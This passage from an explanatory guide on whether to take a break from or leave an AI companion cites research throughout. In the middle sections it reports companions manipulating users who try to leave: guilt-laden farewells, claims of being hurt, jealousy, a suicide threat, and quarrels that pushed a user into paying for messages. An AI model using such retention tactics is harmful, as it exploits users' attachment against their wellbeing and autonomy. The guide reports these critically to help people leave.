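Whether the break is worthwhile also depends on how long she would otherwise go on. Without craving, the break improves each later month by 3.6 on average, which makes up for the loss of 4 within two months. With craving, it improves each month by only 0.6, so making up the loss takes seven months.

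A break is also worth nothing if its result couldn't change Carla's decision. Suppose she were 90% sure at the start that the talks were good for her. After a bad result she would still be 69% sure, and another month would be worth 2.3 on average, so she would carry on. But the companion may be the reason for her confidence, so she should take the starting probability from evidence such as her phone log and Priya's opinion, not from how sure she feels.

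### Why early craving is weak evidence

On the third evening of a break, Carla will probably miss the companion. Missing it doesn't tell her whether it was good for her, because people miss cigarettes as well as good friends.

How much people crave a chatbot doesn't always match how much they benefit from it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants grew sadder to part from a chatbot while enjoying it less. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so part of it was probably a reaction to the ending. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI and felt sad, anxious or incomplete. Several posts in the study describe use that interfered with daily life, such as skipping meals while absorbed in a story.

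The benefits of stopping may also arrive later than the discomfort. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in daily social contact between the two groups widened over the fortnight. Someone who started again on day three would have gone through most of the boredom before gaining much extra social contact. Early relief is weak evidence too, since it can come from the novelty of having quit.

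Carla will learn more from the second week. If she has rung Priya twice and gone to bed at ten, and the restlessness is fading, she can probably do without the talks. If she has tried to find someone else to sort out her day with and still has nobody, the companion may have been useful. She should also pick an ordinary fortnight, because Christmas would probably affect her more than the break from the companion. If the result is unclear, she can go back for two weeks and then stop again. If the same changes follow each time she stops or restarts, they are much less likely to be a coincidence.

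Omar can also use a longer break from his app of short clips to see whether his love of novels comes back. Whether he should keep the app depends partly on that, and he can't find out while he is still watching clips every evening.

### What makes leaving hard

When a user says goodbye, some AI companions immediately try to keep the user from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion, and then sent one of a set of ordinary goodbyes. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon.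 Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, claimed that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

To test whether a chatbot's reply to a farewell can keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain goodbye in return stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed 42 seconds.

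Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who told the companion that it had been "more than enough".

A minute and a half is a short time, and these participants had been told when to say goodbye. The experiment also doesn't show that such lines keep customers. De Freitas and colleagues report that in a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to drop the app. But guilt may well work better on Carla, who has known her companion for two years, than on people who had known Jessie for fifteen minutes. She can avoid the exchange by closing the app without saying good night, which is common. The researchers found farewells in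 only 12% to 23% of real conversations from three chatbots.

Ending the relationship is harder than ending a conversation. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion had insulted her and told her what to wear. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

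Other participants described gentler ways that companions held on to them. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it said it had missed her. Another woman's companion sent her jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. A third woman's companion picked quarrels and blocked her. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

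Chen and Hiniker argue that products like these exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. Their examples support that, but they interviewed 16 people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their companions, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. The interviews also can't establish why a companion said what it did. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on a mentally ill character from a book. The woman needed protection from the threat whatever its cause, but it may have come from the role rather than from any training to keep customers.

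Some obstacles to leaving lie outside the companion's replies. Subscriptions renew themselves, years of conversation may be hard to export, and many places still have no law that requires an easy exit. Someone who has let friendships lapse also has less to return to. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had long wanted to quit but kept putting it off. The user had stayed up with chatbots into the early hours before work and had stopped writing fan fiction. Eventually, the user removed the chatbots from every device, left the forums about them and cancelled the subscription. One post can't show that this works, but the plan is sensible because it removes several routes back at once.

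### Benefits and grief

People who keep their companions often have good reasons. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker's other paper on the same 16 people, reports that companions improved participants' sense of well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some participants also came to expect better treatment from human partners, and felt able to wait for someone who would provide it. Ten of the 16 relationships were still going at the time of the study.

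Some of the same group compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, or said it had left them less interested in dating people. Participants' accounts shouldn't be dismissed just because they are self-reported and approval can mislead. A young man who says his companion understands what it is like to be autistic, when his relatives don't, may be describing the most comfortable conversation he has all week. Anyone who advises him to leave should have some idea of what would replace that conversation.

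Users can also lose a companion without choosing to. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with something like grief. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) began the research for *Large Language Lovers* after GPT-5's release in August 2025 caused an outcry among people with AI partners. They examined about 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by the company, such as a new model or stricter safety rules, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Many tried to restore the old personality with written instructions or moved it to another company's product.

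It is wrong to mock such grief. The person has lost a daily source of comfort and a shared history, usually with no say in the matter, and may have nobody to tell who won't laugh. People can also grieve for a companion they know is artificial, so the pain doesn't depend on being mistaken about what it was. Namvarpour and colleagues describe recent proposals for notice before a service ends, help with the transition, and a way for users to take their histories with them.

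Grief shows how attached someone was, but like craving, it doesn't show that the attachment was good for them. Carla hasn't lost her companion yet, but the company can alter or close it whenever it likes, so she should consider that risk when deciding whether to continue. If she has other people to talk to when that happens, the loss will be smaller.

### Changing the terms

For many users, the best answer will be to keep part of what they have. The possible changes have rather different evidence behind them.

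*A cooler tone* is the change with the most evidence behind it. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of their chatbot produced more attachment than cold ones, but people rated the two about equally helpful. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level. Several large providers now let users choose a more professional manner. That setting may alter the tone less than the researchers did, but it is easy to try.

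*Turning off memory* helps Carla check whether the companion's advice depends on flattering facts about her. It may do little to reduce her attachment, since memory had hardly any effect on attachment in the same trial.

*Turning off notifications* stops the system from starting conversations. It would have spared the woman visiting her boyfriend those messages, though she could still have looked for them.

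*A time limit* is useful if something other than the system enforces it. For two years Carla has tried to stop at ten, but she usually stops after eleven, so another promise to herself won't help much. A lock that her phone applies at ten, with a code only Priya knows, might work better.

*Switching product* can make a large difference, as the gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish suggests. But apps change, so before Carla pays for a new one, she should say good night to it a few times and see how it responds. If she copies two years of notes into it, she may carry over the old companion's portrayal of her sister.

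*Keeping one use and dropping another* suits a system that is good at one thing. Carla could use an ordinary chatbot for feedback on her stories and take her quarrels to Priya. Avoiding personal subjects may not reduce dependence. Personal subjects increased reliance in the four-week trial, but Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people given personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. Carla's better reason to stop discussing her sister with the companion is that it has handled the subject badly.

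The uses of a personal agent are easier to separate. A user can let it book the flight they have picked but forbid it to suggest destinations. The father who dislikes video games could similarly let his son keep playing but remove the payment card.

Whatever terms Carla changes, she should set a date to check whether the change is still in place. If she has reversed it by then, she will know that changing the terms isn't enough.

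### A procedure

1. *Look for signs that call for stopping now.* These include a system that encourages self-harm or violence, threatens to harm itself if the user leaves, urges a child to keep secrets, persists with sexual content after a refusal, or spends money without permission. They also include a user who is missing meals, work or whole nights of sleep and can't cut down. A trial break is the wrong tool here, because nobody needs two more weeks of evidence. If the companion threatens suicide, it may help to remember that the program can't carry out the threat. The user should save a screenshot for a complaint, close the app and tell someone.

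2. *Make the exit safe.* If the user might harm themselves, the first step is to call the emergency services or a crisis line and stay with them. The app can wait a few minutes. For someone who is distressed but not in danger, a friend or relative should be there on the first evenings, and a doctor or therapist should know what is happening. Whether to stop at once or over a week or two depends on the person, unless the system itself is urging harm. A parent shouldn't delete a twelve-year-old's companion secretly overnight. The child will feel the loss anyway, and may learn to hide the next one. A man with dementia may not remember why a familiar voice has gone, so his daughter should have the songs he likes ready before she removes it.

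3. *Set the terms of the break.* If there is no emergency, the user chooses a start date and a review date at least two weeks later, and writes down what would count as a good or bad result. Carla writes that she will look at her bedtimes, her calls to Priya, her visits to her sister and the pages she has written. She arranges something for the hour when she usually talks to the companion, since an empty hour would make the break a test of boredom.

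4. *Close the ways back.* She exports anything she wants to keep, cancels the automatic renewal, turns off notifications and takes the app off her phone. She doesn't announce the break to the companion. If she slips one evening, she notes it and carries on, because an imperfect break can still tell her something.

5. *Review on the date, with someone else.* Carla and Priya compare the fortnight with what Carla wrote beforehand, and give more weight to the second week than the first. They do this before she opens the app again. If the result is unclear, she can extend the break or repeat it later, but she shouldn't treat the end of the fortnight as permission to go back.

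6. *Set conditions for return.* A good reason to return names something the user missed and couldn't find elsewhere. "It will have missed me" isn't one. The return should be for a stated use and a limited time, with another review already in the diary, and the user should agree in advance on what would end it for good. Carla might allow herself two evenings a week until the end of March, with the phone locked at ten and no talk about her sister. If she misses two planned Sunday visits in that time without a reason that Priya accepts, she deletes the account.
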